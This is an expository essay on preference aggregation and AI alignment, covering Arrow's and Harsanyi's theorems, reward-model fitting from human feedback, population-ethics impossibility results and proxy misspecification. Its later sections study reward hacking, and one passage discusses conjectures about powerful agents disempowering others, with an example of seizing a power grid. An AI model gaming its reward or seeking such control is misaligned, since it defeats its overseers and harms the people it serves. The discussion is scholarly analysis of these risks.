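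Arrow's theorem applies to any agent that needs a complete and transitive ranking for the group, including one that has no utility function and so does not maximise expected utility. An agent could avoid the theorem by allowing preferential gaps and ranking one option above another only when everyone does. In the three-person example, though, this rule would give the agent no guidance, because the three people don't agree on the order of any two options.

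Arrow's rules also use only people's rankings, not how strongly Ann prefers the clinic or whether it matters more to her than the library does to Ben. If Ann needs dialysis three times a week and Ben would like somewhere quiet to read, most people would think that relevant. Amartya Sen later showed that letting the rules use each person's utilities does not remove the impossibility unless those utilities can also be compared between people.

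### Harsanyi's theorem

Preferences over lotteries contain information about strength. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used them to reach a more encouraging result. Suppose that every person satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the agent does too, and that they all assign the same probabilities. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent. Then the agent's utility function must have the form

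U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where u₁ to uₙ are the people's utility functions, w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights and c is a constant. Earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken this kind of summing for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out.

Harsanyi's condition about indifference allows negative weights. The online post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI and replaces the condition with a more natural one, that the agent prefers A to B whenever everyone does. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) Under this condition, if there is at least one pair of options where everyone strictly prefers the same one, the weights can all be zero or more, with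 at least one above zero.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose each lottery gives Ann an expected utility x and Ben an expected utility y. If two lotteries give the same x and the same y, both people are indifferent between them, so the agent must be too. The agent's expected utility therefore depends only on x and y. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries averages their x values and their y values. It also averages the agent's expected utilities, because the agent satisfies the axioms too. Other mixtures give weighted averages in the same way, and the only functions of x and y that behave like this have the form w₁x + w₂y + c.

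An agent with some other utility function can act against everyone's preferences. Suppose the clinic is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, the library is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and the park is now worth 0.4 to each. An agent that cares about equality might take the lower of the two utilities as its own. It would then value the clinic and the library at 0 and the park at 0.4, so it would build the park. But Ann and Ben would both prefer to toss a coin between the clinic and the library, which is worth 0.5 to each.

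One objection concerns fairness. Suppose the clinic and the library are the only options, and that without the agent Ann and Ben would fight over them, each with a 0.3 chance of winning. If the agent must leave neither of them worse off in expectation, it can't build the clinic, which gives Ben 0, or the library, which gives Ann 0, so it has to toss a coin. But an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results, because its utility for the toss is the average of the two. A commenter on the post gave a similar example and concluded that preferences shaped by fairness or bargaining may violate the axioms. Another commenter replied that people could toss the coin first and then build an agent that serves the winner. This gives Ann and Ben 0.5 each, but, as the first commenter answered, the agent's utility function would then not represent what they jointly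 want.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of people with fixed preferences. According to the post, an agent might otherwise have an incentive to create, remove or change people to raise its total. Separate impossibility theorems cover comparisons between populations of different sizes. The theorem is about preferences, so it does not show that the weighted sum measures how well off people are.

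Within these limits, an expected-utility maximiser can serve a group whose members disagree. If it gives each person's utility a positive weight, it will never choose an option when everyone prefers another available one. It avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem because it doesn't satisfy the theorem's independence condition. For example, if Ann comes to want the clinic more strongly, the agent may switch from the library to the clinic even though nobody's ranking of the two has changed.

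### Where the weights come from

With the utilities above and equal weights, the clinic and the library each have a total of 1. But the scale of a person's utility function is arbitrary, so we can multiply all of Ben's numbers by ten without changing his preferences. The library then has the higher total, 10 to 1. If we multiply Ann's numbers by ten instead, the clinic has the higher total, 10 to 1. Even if the agent knew Ann's and Ben's preferences over every possible lottery, it could not work out from them which scale to use.

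A common proposal is to give each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. This treats people alike in one sense, but the result then depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose somebody suggests a casino, which Ann puts at 0.5 and Ben, who hates gambling, puts at −9. Rescaling Ben's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives the casino 0, the clinic 0.9 and the library 1. The clinic's total is now 1.9 and the library's is still 1. Ben therefore loses the library because of his strong dislike of the casino, even though nobody is going to choose the casino.

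Another approach is to look for a unit that means the same for everyone. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing people's utilities using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the clinic would make Ann forty barely noticeable steps happier and the library would make Ben twenty steps happier, we could scale their utilities so that Ann's gain counts twice as much as Ben's. This assumes that a step counts the same whoever experiences it. The unit also measures happiness, and people sometimes prefer things that won't make them happier.

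A third option is to avoid utility scales. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers people who have different reward functions and must share one policy. It measures how highly a person ranks a policy by the share of all possible policies she likes better or worse than it, and then applies methods such as approval voting. Multiplying her rewards by ten doesn't change the result, but the method also ignores how much she cares about the outcome.

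Each of these methods involves a moral judgement. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this is unavoidable. Designers who ask people what they want, instead of relying on a moral theory, must still decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and which procedure to use. One of their examples is a system that decides whether to remove a post with the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. One factor favours removing the post, two favour leaving it up, and each option has one factor against it. A rule that requires at least two favourable factors permits only leaving it up, while a rule that lets any unfavourable factor veto an option permits neither. Their argument is philosophical, but the scaling example proves the part about weights.

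### When people disagree about probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Without this assumption, respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with maximising expected utility.

Suppose two leaders are considering war with each other, and each thinks he has a 0.8 chance of winning. For each of them, winning is worth 1, losing −2 and peace 0. War then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 for each leader, so both prefer it to peace. An agent that gives their utilities equal weight prefers peace whatever probabilities it uses, because the total utility of war is 1 − 2 = −1 whoever wins.

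The agent could side with the leaders by favouring one of them. If it adopts the first leader's probabilities and gives his utility a weight of 0.8 and the other's 0.2, war is worth

0.8 × (0.8 − 0.4) + 0.2 × (0.2 − 1.6) = 0.04,

which is just better than peace. But if losing were worth −3, both leaders would still prefer war, which would be worth 0.2 to each, while the agent would put it at −0.28. The economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this problem is general. Roughly, when people's utilities and probabilities differ enough, the only expected-utility rankings that respect every unanimous preference are ones that copy a single person's.

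The usual reply is that the leaders' agreement is spurious. They both want war, but for incompatible reasons, since they can't both have a 0.8 chance of winning. A leader prefers war only if he thinks his chance is above two thirds, so if they agreed on the probabilities, at least one would prefer peace. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that unanimous preferences need to be respected only where people agree about the relevant probabilities. They proved that an expected-utility maximiser can meet this weaker condition by using a weighted sum of people's utilities as its utility function and a weighted combination of their probabilities as its own.

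The post on Harsanyi's theorem gives a related reply. An advanced AI could estimate probabilities better than anyone, so it should respect what people would all want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did. This seems right when the leaders disagree because each has seen different intelligence reports. It is less clear what the agent should do if they would still disagree after seeing the same evidence, because then its estimate is one more opinion.

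These replies change what the agent is aligned with. An agent that keeps the peace goes against what both leaders now prefer, so by the definition used so far it is aligned with neither of them, though it may be aligned with what they would prefer if they were better informed. An agent without a single expected-utility ranking could respect their actual preferences, but it would then start a war that at least one of them wants only because he is mistaken about his chances.

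### What training on human feedback does

Companies that train language models on human feedback already combine many people's preferences by fitting a single reward function to everyone's comparisons. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that people choose between two answers Boltzmann-rationally. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out that this assumption suits people who are all making noisy guesses at one truth, but is harder to justify when people disagree because they have different values.

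If the reward function can assign any number to any answer, and people compare every pair of answers equally often, the method ranks answers by their Borda count. So with the five residents above, it would give the library a higher reward than the clinic, although three of the five prefer the clinic. But it would never go against a unanimous preference.

In practice, a reward function also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it must work from their features. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which each answer is described by a list of numbers and its reward is a weighted sum of them. They assume that each person's preferences also take this form and that everyone ranks all the answers. Even so, they prove that with the Bradley-Terry model and a wide range of similar methods, the best-fitting reward function can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers.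 These methods can also fail to reproduce a ranking when a majority supports its order for every pair of answers. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say that correcting it restores the result.

A method fitted to people's choices can go against all of them. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why, using an example with one person. Suppose an answer has two features, accuracy and politeness, and the person gives them weights of 0.5 and 1.

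| Answer | Accuracy | Politeness | Her score | Reward with weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.1 |

She prefers A to C and C to B. If the squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1, more weight on one feature means less on the other. Two of her three comparisons involve A, which differs from the other answers mainly in accuracy, so the method reduces the Bradley-Terry loss, which measures how badly the rewards fit her choices, most by putting nearly all the weight on accuracy. The loss is about 1.34 with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0 on the other feature, and about 1.68 with her own weights scaled down to the permitted size. The method therefore chooses weights close to 1 and 0, and ranks B above C.

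Ordinary training doesn't have to include such a limit, but disagreement between people has a similar effect. When some people prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a large difference in reward fits one group's preferences very badly, so training keeps the difference small.

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward function. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width with suitably bounded parameters. Their polynomial counterexamples get larger as the degree rises, from 8 answers for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. So a developer who knew the comparisons in advance could choose a polynomial of high enough degree to fit them, but no fixed degree is enough for every set of comparisons.

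### Repairs, and how much the failures matter

There are ways to avoid these failures. Ge and colleagues propose a rule based on how many other answers each answer beats by a majority. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the most such wins among those that a weighted sum of features can place there without violating a unanimous preference. The rule reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists and a weighted sum can express it. Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the standard method and change the data. They prove that, under some further assumptions, the resulting linear reward function respects unanimity if the compared pairs differ in all directions equally often and by the same amount, although it can still go against a majority.

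Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each answer's reward and look for the smallest corrections that make the ranking respect unanimous and majority preferences. Suppose three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. No weight on that feature can put the middle answer first, but a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 to the middle answer can. The corrections don't carry over to new answers, so the researchers also developed a version that makes the uncorrected reward function as good as possible. This version doesn't guarantee that the ranking respects unanimous and majority preferences, but on a dataset of real people's judgements it violated them 16.12 per cent less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

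Developers also hear from only a sample of people. For questions with two possible answers, Qiu proves that following the majority of a large enough sample does nearly as well for the whole population as the best available policy. But even the best policy may go against many people's preferences. If we ask Ann, Ben and Cleo about each pair of buildings, we get nine votes, and no consistent ranking agrees with more than five of them. For questions with three or more possible answers, Qiu proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's, but their conditions need to hold only with high probability as the sample grows.

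The theorems about unanimity show that failures can happen but not how often. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Thousands of raters will also rarely be unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that guide the comparisons. A model could then give a higher reward to the less helpful and more harmful of two answers.

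These failures come from how developers fit the reward function, and an agent that maximises expected reward could just as well use a function produced by Ge and colleagues' rule. That function would still only rank the answers, which is not enough for choices under risk.

### Stronger claims from position papers

The position paper *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement makes alignment impossible, because no single policy can be morally acceptable to every group. Its formal assumption is that some action is acceptable to one group and not to another, but this doesn't rule out an action that every group accepts. If one group accepts the clinic or the park and another accepts the library or the park, both accept the park. The conclusion follows only if no option is acceptable to every group, and then it is true by definition.

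Habib and colleagues also claim that when each group accepts only its own favourite action, a method that maximises welfare will choose among the actions with equal probability and so fail every group. They cite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem concerns whether voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, and it does not imply equal probabilities. Maximising welfare does not imply them either, at least if welfare is the total of the groups' approval. With three groups, the total is 1 whether the method always chooses one group's favourite or gives each favourite a one-third chance.

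*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), another position paper, makes the more modest claim that human values do not define a unique and unchanging target. Großmann considers the reply that AI should follow principles people agreed on through a fair process, and answers that we would then have to define a fair process. The scaling example supports the claim about uniqueness, since preferences alone don't determine the weights. But there can be several acceptable targets. An agent that gave Ann twice Ben's weight would build the clinic, and one that gave Ben twice Ann's weight would build the library. Neither agent would ever choose an option that Ann and Ben both liked less than an available alternative.

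## Moral standards that no single ranking satisfies

Harsanyi's theorem combines the utilities of a fixed set of people, but many large decisions also affect who will exist. If a health ministry moves money from hip replacements to fertility treatment, more people will be born and some older people will be in more pain. An agent that chooses between such policies has to compare populations of different sizes. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations meets all of a handful of conditions that each seem hard to deny.

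*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws from these proofs the conclusion in its subtitle, "or why your AGI should not have a utility function". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The argument also covers narrower systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as autonomous weapons, risk assessments in criminal courts and software that allocates doctors' time.

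### Four conditions that form a cycle

The simpler of the two theorems Eckersley uses comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It compares populations by the lifetime welfare of their members, where a life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Other things being equal, a ranking should meet four conditions:

- Quality: some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population in which everyone's life is barely worth living.
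- Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people and any lower level of welfare, there is a larger group at that lower level such that it would be at least as good for everybody in both groups to share any given level in between.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
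- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.

Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a three-step proof that they conflict. Here it is with numbers.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| B | 1,000 people at 101 and 999,000 at 1 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |
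| C | 1,000,000 people at 2 | 2,000,000 | 2 |
| D | 1,000,000 people at 3 | 3,000,000 | 3 |

B is at least as good as A by dominance addition, because the original thousand gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. C is at least as good as B by inequality aversion, if 999,000 is a large enough group (if not, we can use a larger one). D is better than C by egalitarian dominance. By transitivity, D is better than A. But if A is the kind of population the quality condition describes, A is at least as good as D, which is a contradiction.

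Familiar moral theories each violate one condition. Ranking populations by total welfare puts D first and A last, which violates quality. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking populations by average welfare puts A first and B last, which violates dominance addition.

Eckersley's other theorem comes from Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). As Eckersley presents it, every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unattractive implications. One is that adding a few people in torment can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. Theories designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion risk having this implication. Suppose we subtract 10 from each person's welfare before adding everyone up, so that lives barely worth living count against a population. Adding ten people at welfare 5 then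 changes the total by 10 × (5 − 10) = −50, while adding one person at −10 changes it by only −20.

### Five responses

Eckersley considers five responses. One is that present AI systems make decisions too small for the theorems to matter. Eckersley agrees that the stakes are lower but says the same tensions already arise in bureaucracies and in the software that supports their decisions.

Having machines learn their objectives from people, instead of having programmers write them down, doesn't help if the machine learns a complete ranking. Supervisors who compared the populations in the table two at a time might well choose B over A, C over B, D over C and A over D, and no ranking fits all four answers.

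Another response is to look for a better trade-off between competing aims, such as total and average welfare. Suppose an agent adds the total to 100,000 times the average. It values A at 10.1 million and D at 3.3 million, so it prefers A. But it assigns 30.3 million to a larger population of ten million people with welfare 3 each, so it prefers that population to A and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley argues that more elaborate schemes, such as a "parliament" in which moral theories vote, also need an exchange rate between the theories and are still subject to the theorems.

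Some philosophers accept one of the unattractive implications, usually the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion may also not be enough to escape the impossibility. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius replaces the quality condition with a weaker and more convincing one and still proves an impossibility. Ranking by total welfare has other unattractive implications too. It puts a thousand people at −100 together with a million people at 3 above population A, because their total of 2.9 million is higher.

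The response that Eckersley prefers is to make the objective itself uncertain.

Another way out is to question inequality aversion. That condition is plausible partly because we can apparently get from a wonderful life to a barely good one by a finite number of slight losses. Thornley discusses this assumption in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021). Without this assumption, one could hold that no number of barely good lives makes up for losing a wonderful one. Such a ranking can be complete, but if it treats lotteries in the same way, it violates continuity and so has no utility function.

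### Leaving some comparisons open

One way to make an objective uncertain is to use a partial order, a transitive ranking that can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. When a supervisor says she can't choose between two outcomes, existing systems usually infer that she doesn't know which is better or that the two are about equally good. Eckersley thinks she is sometimes torn between aims she can't trade off against each other, and that leaving the outcomes unranked represents this better.

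Eckersley proves that at least two of the conditions behind the cycle must be left uncertain. If we leave open only the comparison between A and D, which the quality condition governs, the other conditions still make B at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and D better than C. By transitivity, D is better than A, so that comparison isn't open. The same argument works for any other single comparison, because the rest of the cycle settles it.

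Two gaps in the cycle are enough. For example, we can rank D above C and C above B, and leave A incomparable with all three. This ranking doesn't meet the quality condition or dominance addition, but it doesn't reverse them either, since it never puts D above A or A above B.

Thomas points out that Arrhenius usually states dominance addition in a weaker form, which requires only that the original population is not better than the enlarged one. If B and A are incomparable, this weaker condition is met, so only the quality condition fails. One condition must still fail, because the proof of the contradiction never uses completeness. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) proved a similar theorem for rankings that may be incomplete, using somewhat different conditions.

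So gaps in the ranking do not solve the problem on their own. Eckersley's solution also requires us to accept a ranking that doesn't meet a condition, as long as it doesn't contradict that condition. One could reasonably prefer this to average welfare, which meets three of the four conditions but puts A above B. That preference is a moral judgement, though, and does not follow from the theorem.

A ranking with gaps also doesn't determine what an agent should do when the best options are incomparable. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, treating the options as equally good, or doing research to break the tie, and admits that none of these is ideal.

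### Putting probabilities on rankings

The other way to make an objective uncertain is to spread probability over several complete rankings. An agent might be 70 per cent sure that A is better than D and 30 per cent sure of the reverse. Eckersley proves that if n conditions form a cycle, at least one of them must be violated with probability at least 1/n.

Eckersley derives this from inequalities between pairwise probabilities, but there is a shorter argument. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition in the cycle. The probabilities of violating each condition therefore add up to at least 1, so they can't all be below 1/n.

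For the four populations, the minimum is 25 per cent. An agent can reach it by giving equal probability to four rankings that each violate a different condition, but it then has a 25 per cent credence that C is better than D, which nobody believes. If it instead divides its probability equally between total and average welfare, it is certain that D is better than C, but it has a 50 per cent chance of violating quality and the same chance of violating dominance addition.

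An agent of this kind can use more information than a partial order provides. For example, it could choose the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

An agent with this kind of uncertainty can still maximise a utility function. If each ranking comes with utilities on a common scale, the agent can weight those utilities by the probability it assigns to each ranking and maximise the average, which is itself a utility function. The average ranks A, B, C and D completely, so it violates at least one condition. Eckersley wants high-stakes systems to show uncertainty about the best action in some cases, and an agent that always follows the average would not show it.

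Eckersley also offers two conjectures. The "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain, open-ended and always increasing will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. The "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do this unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley doesn't prove either conjecture, but notes that totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty.

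The second conjecture seems doubtful. Suppose an agent isn't sure whether to maximise total or average welfare, and taking control of the power grid would increase both. Taking control is then better under every objective the agent considers possible, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to hold back. One could answer that people who stand in the way of both objectives count as a threat to them, but then the exception would allow much of what the conjecture was supposed to exclude.

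### Does the theorem support the subtitle?

Suppose a minister accepts all four conditions and strictly prefers B to A, C to B, D to C, and A to D. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever population an agent chooses, she prefers another one. Doing nothing doesn't help, since it also leads to some population. So no agent can be aligned with her when all four populations are available, whether it maximises expected utility, follows rules or tosses coins.

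The cycle causes no such problem if most of her preferences in it are weak. Suppose she prefers D to C but is indifferent about every other pair. Her preferences still violate transitivity, because she is indifferent between D and A and between A and C. But an agent with a utility of 1 for D and 0 for the others never chooses an option when she prefers another available one.

A utility function does make things worse in one case. If the minister with the strict cycle only had to choose between two populations at a time, an agent with a list of her preferences could follow them every time, while an agent with a utility function over populations would have to go against at least one. But the agent with the list would be vulnerable to a money pump, because it would pay for each switch from A through B, C and D and back to A.

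Now suppose her preferences have gaps but no cycle. We can often represent such preferences by a set of utility functions, where she prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first at least as much expected utility as the second and at least one gives it more. Total and average welfare together represent exactly the ranking described above. Both rank D above C and C above B, but they rank A differently.

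An agent that maximises a weighted sum of these functions, with every weight above zero, is aligned with her. If she prefers one option to another, the preferred option scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one, so its weighted sum is higher and the agent won't choose the other option over it. The agent from earlier that added the total to 100,000 times the average would choose A, and one that gave both a weight of 1 would choose D. Neither would choose B or C when D was available. The argument is the same as for Ann and Ben, except that the conflict is now between standards that one person holds.

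So an expected-utility maximiser can be aligned with the kind of partial order that Eckersley recommends. The theorem shows that no complete ranking can meet all four conditions, but that doesn't imply that a machine shouldn't have one. To justify the subtitle, Eckersley would need to give a reason why a machine shouldn't settle questions that people have left open.

### Questions that people leave open

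*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his elderly mother. He had a preferential gap between the two, meaning that he didn't prefer either option but wasn't indifferent between them. Suppose one reasonable way of weighing his reasons scores joining 6 and staying 4, and another scores joining 4 and staying 6. A place in a better-equipped unit would raise the scores for joining to 6.5 and 4.5, but he would still be torn because the second way still favours staying. Philosophers call this the small improvement test, which checks whether slightly improving one option settles the choice.

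An agent that counts the two ways of weighing equally values joining the better unit at 5.5 and staying at 5. It therefore sends the student to war because of the better equipment, and it would send every student in his position. This counts as aligned under the definition used so far, because he doesn't prefer staying.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that these values are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that no common scale settles how to trade them off. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An agent with complete preferences could steer people towards one of these lives before they had formed a preference themselves. It might do the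 same with careers or with how a society is organised.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge the assumption that aligning AI means satisfying preferences. According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026), most AI systems deployed at scale still rest on the assumption that following people's preferences amounts to following their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do accept utility functions in narrow settings such as buying groceries. There, they say, people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, and a single reward function can represent that well enough.

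One reply is that the student may want to make the decision himself, which is also a preference. Suppose that choosing for himself adds 1 to either option, under both ways of weighing. Then the agent gets 6 if he chooses to stay and 6.5 if he chooses to join the better unit. Both are more than the 5.5 it could get by deciding for him, so it asks him.

This also answers part of Wang's argument. Wang says an agent designed to optimise cannot tell a hard choice from a tie, because a weighted sum always makes one option better or the two equal. That is true of the agent's own ranking, but the agent can still know that the student has no preference and take that into account, without finding the choice hard itself.

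Wang points out that a person's behaviour doesn't show whether she found a choice hard. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about it, and her behaviour looks the same in each case. Researchers could survey people, but few people distinguish being torn from being indifferent or unsure. Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models that weigh its aims slightly differently, and treating a choice as hard when the models disagree. With the two sets of scores above, the models would disagree about the student, and the agent could leave the decision to him. Wang offers this as a conceptual proposal and doesn't test it.

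Asking also has drawbacks. A self-driving car can't hand control back to the driver every time two ways of distributing risk are incomparable, and Wang accepts that it can be better for the machine to decide in such cases. Choosing arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona also seems harmless. The objection is strongest for rare and important decisions that leave time for thought. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers, discarded those that were worse in every respect than some alternative, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

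### Standards for social roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by the people they affect. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. It shouldn't assume it knows what someone wants. When someone faces a hard choice, it should help them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It should also respect other people's interests and refuse some requests to harm them.

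They argue that developers already do something like this. The people who compare a language model's answers during training usually judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one they would like for themselves. These comparisons are evidence about the standard the model should follow.

Wang objects that such standards can conflict in ways that no common scale resolves. For example, an assistant should respect a person's choices and also protect her from harm. If she asks for help planning a dangerous climb alone in winter, it may be unclear what a good assistant would do, and it may remain unclear even if the climb were slightly more dangerous or she were slightly more determined. Wang also worries that alternatives to preference data rely more on experts and are therefore less democratic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that they want everyone affected to take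 part in setting the standards, though organising such negotiations is harder than collecting millions of clicks.

Any policy is compatible with maximising expected utility, including one that follows a standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it may be possible to align agents that have complete preferences. They disagree with the usual approach mainly about what the agent should aim at.

People may also disagree about the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that systems could follow standards people would agree on if they negotiated, and that where a system has little effect on others, each group can use its own standards. They also expect people to agree more easily on standards than on a ranking of all outcomes. Their reply is plausible for assistants and cars, but it helps less with the health ministry, which can't adopt a separate population policy for each group of citizens.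 The ministry would need standards that specify whether to aim for A or D, or who decides when they don't.

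## Maximising a utility function that is slightly wrong

The designers of a utility function are unlikely to get it exactly right, whether it is meant to represent one patient, a town or a standard, because people's behaviour does not fully reveal what they want. An agent will therefore usually maximise a proxy, a utility function that stands in for the true one. People who worry about this often cite Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

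### Hackable proxies

AI researchers call this reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues define it for a proxy, a true reward function and a set of policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected total proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected total true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π′) > J₁(π) and J₂(π′) < J₂(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy's value and lowers the true value. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable.

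Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. Switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score adds at least one counted room and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner never likes the new set less.

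This changes if the robot can toss a coin. Cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails has an expected proxy reward of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0. The owner values the first policy at 0.5 and the second at 1, so the proxy is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means it includes some policy and every small change to that policy's probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, because those policies also contain an open set.

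Finite sets of policies are more favourable, because Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently and isn't indifferent between all of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must not all lie on one line when we plot how often each leads to each state and action. Treatments that only cure or harm lie on one line, because they differ only in the chance of cure. Any non-constant utility function ranks them by that chance, in either increasing or decreasing order, so two such functions that disagree about one pair disagree about every pair.

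### Why some disagreement is unavoidable

The impossibility arises because expected utility is linear in probabilities. We can therefore mix a good outcome with a bad one to construct a lottery with any value in between.

Suppose two non-constant utility functions over the same finite set of outcomes never strictly disagree about which of two lotteries is better. Then some outcome is best according to both, because otherwise each function would rank its own best outcome strictly above the other's, and they would strictly disagree. By the same argument, some outcome is worst according to both. We can rescale the functions so that both assign 1 to the shared best outcome and 0 to the shared worst.

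If the functions still assign different numbers to some other outcome, choose a number r between them. Under both functions, a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability r and the worst outcome otherwise has expected utility r. One function therefore ranks the other outcome above this lottery, and the other function ranks it below. So two non-constant utility functions rank some pair of lotteries in opposite orders unless they differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant.

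The patient and her agent disagreed because the agent gave "no change" a utility of 0.75 rather than her 0.6. If the agent had used 0.601, they would still disagree about a treatment that cures with probability 0.6005.

Skalse and colleagues use much the same argument for agents that can choose between two policies at random and then stick to their choice. The post *defining and characterising reward hacking* explains it informally. An agent whose actions depend only on its current state can't stick to a random choice. In a hallway, for example, an agent that chooses at random between "always go left" and "always go right" at every step wanders back and forth. The theorem still holds for such agents, but the proof is longer.

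*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for two models of how the environment works. Suppose each model makes some policies better than others, and the two models rank policies differently. Then there are two policies, which may depend on past events, where the first is strictly better than the second under one model and strictly worse under the other.

### How much a small error can cost

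Disagreement alone does little harm. Suppose that, on a suitable scale, the proxy differs from the true utility by at most e on every outcome. The same is then true of every lottery, because an average of errors can't be larger than the largest one. Let a be the option the agent chooses and b the best option available. Then

true(a) ≥ proxy(a) − e

≥ proxy(b) − e

≥ true(b) − 2e.

The middle step holds because the agent chose a by maximising the proxy. So maximising the proxy loses at most 2e, provided the agent has the right probabilities.

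The patient's agent has an error of 0.15, so the bound on its loss is 0.3. But it can lose at most 0.15, because it misjudges only one outcome. To lose the full 0.3, it would have to overrate one option by 0.15 and underrate a better one by the same amount.

The bound does not depend on how many options the agent has or how thoroughly it searches them. However capable the agent is, it can cause a disaster only if its utility function has a large error on some outcome it can bring about.

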